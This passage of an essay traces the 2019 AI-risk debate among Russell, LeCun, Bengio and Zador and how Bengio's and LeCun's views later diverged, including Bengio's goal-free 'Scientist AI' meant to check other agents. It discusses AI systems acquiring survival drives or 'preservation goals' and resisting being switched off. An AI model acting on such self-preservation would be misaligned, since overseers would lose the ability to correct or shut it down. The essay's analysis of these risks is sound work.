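But the remark probably misdescribes the dispute. Nobody in the thread had proposed 99.9%, and none of the three took it up. Russell had said there was "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and putting them into a machine, so he plainly thought the odds were much worse than Bengio's figure if the field went on as before. LeCun denied that the risk was high. They disagreed about how likely failure was, whether or not they also disagreed about how much risk people should accept.

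Bengio conceded to LeCun that "we indeed have much more control over machines than humans," because engineers can design and train a machine's objective. This weakened his comparison with corporations that behave immorally within the law, since nobody can rewrite a corporation's motives directly. He still found it hard "to completely deny" that a future AI could foil its makers' attempts to set its objective. But he also told LeCun that both of them were describing something "quite different from the terminator scenarios" in the media. In 2019 he was a cautious mediator who thought the danger was distant and the research worth starting.

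### How readers judged the debate

Alex Turner wrote in his review that he didn't think people had "significantly changed their minds". He argued against including the debate in LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2019. Rob Bensinger had nominated it because he thought it might help people who already knew the field understand why it wasn't converging on safety, and might help newcomers looking for the views of its leaders. Turner agreed about the first group but thought the debate could disorient newcomers. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, and said that LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, such as the one in their article that people choose an AI's objective, so it need not be one that rewards seeking power.

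Several LessWrong readers thought the two sides had talked past each other. One said everybody agreed that safeguards were needed but disagreed about the default course of AI development. Engineers can learn from accidents as they go if AI is like other technologies, but need to do much of the work beforehand if it isn't. Another reader attributed the disagreement to working habits, saying that LeCun prefers to tinker, fix problems as they appear and explain the results later, whereas Russell wants a theory before anyone builds the system. A third replied that LeCun's approach might be better for making AI more capable but still wrong for making it safe.

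Pace defended the thread as something like a minimum viable product of a debate, and said it was the first time he had seen these people really have this conversation. The complaint about talking past each other is fair for much of the later thread, where LeCun kept describing how societies correct mistakes while Russell kept returning to systems too powerful to correct. It is less fair to the opening, where LeCun answered the coffee problem directly and Zador changed his claim after Russell replied to him. Turner's verdict is still about right, because the concessions didn't change anyone's conclusion about how dangerous AI was.

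### Bengio's change of view

Bengio later changed his mind. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he says he realised in 2023 that AI was on a course that "could be very dangerous for humanity, for democracy". He then shifted his work towards understanding the risks and building AI that would not harm people.

LeCun was slow to accept how much his friend Bengio's views had changed. In spring 2023 he told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Facebook that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI was likely to kill everyone. Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. LeCun replied that he didn't want to speak for Bengio but doubted that Bengio feared an uncontrollable "hard takeoff", a very sudden leap in what AI can do. Soon afterwards, LeCun urged experts who didn't believe in extinction threats to speak up, and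 he and Bengio argued on Facebook again, as The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* recounts.

Bengio has since taken back much of what he granted LeCun in 2019. He told the World Economic Forum (2026) that AIs "have goals that we did not put in". He compared training an AI to raising a baby tiger, which is cute and fun when small but may grow up to be dangerous. He said developers choose the experiences an AI learns from, but "we don't really know what we're going to get". LeCun had cited the education of children as evidence that people know how to correct bad values. Bengio now uses the same comparison to argue that the teacher doesn't control the result.

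He has also given a new reason to doubt the argument from missing instincts. In another conversation with the World Economic Forum, he said that evolution made people want to survive and that, surprisingly, the same tendency was beginning to appear in AI systems. He suggested that one reason might be pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. If he is right, a machine could pick up something like a survival instinct by imitating people, even though it didn't evolve and nobody built the instinct in. Zador and LeCun didn't consider this route in their article. It also differs from Russell's route, in which a machine works out that it can't finish its task while switched off.

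The two explanations suggest different remedies. Better training data might remove a copied habit, but it wouldn't remove a subgoal that follows from the machine's task.

### An AI that only understands

Bengio calls his remedy "Scientist AI", a goal-free system that his organisation LawZero is developing. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), he argues that people can't simply make AIs "dumb", so they have to control the AIs' harmful intentions. Fortune (2026) describes Scientist AI as a system that gives truthful answers by probabilistic reasoning and doesn't try to please or persuade anyone.

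Bengio models his proposed predictor on the laws of physics, which make it possible to predict where a ball will land but contain no preference about where it should. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explained how training might produce such a predictor. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.) He would rewrite the training data so that verified facts have a different form from claims that people made. For example, "water boils at 100 degrees at sea level" could appear as a fact, while an advertisement would appear as "the manufacturer says this kettle is completely safe". The system could then learn that manufacturers say such things without learning that the kettle is safe. A user could ask for the system's own estimate of whether the kettle is safe, rather than for what a manufacturer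 would say.

According to the summary of his talk, such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Even so, it can be wrong, especially if people label a false claim as a verified fact. It can also stay silent about a danger, so someone who treats its silence as approval could come to harm.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which sets out the Scientist AI approach, argues that "understanding is intrinsically safer than acting". A Scientist AI would check the actions of other agents, help human researchers, and help build smarter AI more safely. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Bengio presented the approach at Davos in January 2026 as a protection against AI systems that develop unwanted subgoals. In 2019 he had attributed that worry mainly to Russell.

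Bengio's proposal uses the difference between knowing what people want and caring about it in a way that nobody did in the 2019 thread. He hopes to build a machine that understands what people want but doesn't care about anything, then use its understanding to stop machines that have goals. His plan doesn't require understanding to produce good behaviour, only that a machine can understand without having goals of its own.

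Bengio has become more optimistic about a possible solution since he began this work, but not about the industry's present course. In May 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* that Bengio had warned that machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten humanity with extinction within ten years.

### LeCun's answer to Bengio

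LeCun's basic view changed much less. In spring 2023 he wrote that AI systems would have to be "specifically designed" to take over, and that people would obviously design them not to. He also said that, at worst, researchers wouldn't find a good way to make such systems safe and so wouldn't deploy them. This repeats the argument that designers will have good sense, and adds the assumption that companies would hold back a product they couldn't make safe.

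In February 2026, LeCun and Bengio both spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Panda, 2026) reports that LeCun, by then executive chairman of AMI Labs, called the obsession with human-level AI overhyped. He also answered Bengio in a post. The text of the post comes from *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), in which a blogger pasted it into a chatbot and attributed it to LeCun. This is a weak source for the exact wording, but the argument closely matches what LeCun says elsewhere.

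In the post's summary, Bengio says that AI should make predictions without any goal, because goals could bias it and give it dangerous drives. LeCun completely disagreed, writing, "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." He accepted that large language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but said this was because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wanted systems that "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", within safety guardrails.

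In 2019, LeCun thought AI systems couldn't stray from what they had learned because they worked without regard to an objective, and he saw this as a reason not to worry. In the 2026 post, he says language models are unsafe because they lack an objective. Both statements can be true, because a system that never deviates from what it learned is still dangerous if it learned dangerous behaviour. But in that case, LeCun has accepted a source of danger that his 2019 article left out. A machine that emulates people may also emulate their wish to survive or dominate, even though it never evolved. He and Bengio now describe similar problems with language models but recommend opposite solutions.

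A month before the summit, LeCun had said he never believed that AI systems were "intrinsically dangerous" or that it was a mistake to put them in everyone's hands. He may have meant AI in general, but the systems most people had were language models. He had also helped make these models available by arguing vehemently, with another Meta executive, for the open release of Meta's Llama 2, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Open release lets many outsiders look for faults, which fits his belief in correction. It also makes point (2) of his 2019 list harder to carry out, because a company can't update copies that other people have downloaded and prefer to keep.

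LeCun's claim that nothing useful lacks an objective depends on which kind of objective he means. Engineers train a weather model to reduce its forecasting errors, so it has an objective in training. Once it is running, people find it useful even though it doesn't try to change the weather. Bengio proposes to do without goals only in the running system. The world model in LeCun's own design is a similar predictor. The important difference is that LeCun's machine acts on its predictions, whereas Bengio's can leave the decision to people.

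LeCun's wording also obscures the designers' choice of whether the goal or the guardrails come first when they conflict. According to the post, the machine must fulfil its goal and obey its guardrails. But a delivery robot that has to bring medicine by noon and may never cross on red can't do both if every traffic light on the way is stuck on red.

Bengio softened his own side of the contrast two months later. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said he had understood Scientist AI to be a non-agent that can't take actions by design, and asked whether the idea was more compatible with agency than people had appreciated. "Yes," Bengio said, adding that people had missed this partly because of how he had presented it, "which could have been better". He had heavily emphasized predictors that have no hidden goals. Nothing in his answer suggests that LeCun's criticism prompted it, but the answer brings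 their positions closer. If a Scientist AI can be part of a system that acts, someone has to give that system a goal, and Bengio, like LeCun, will need to explain how to choose it.
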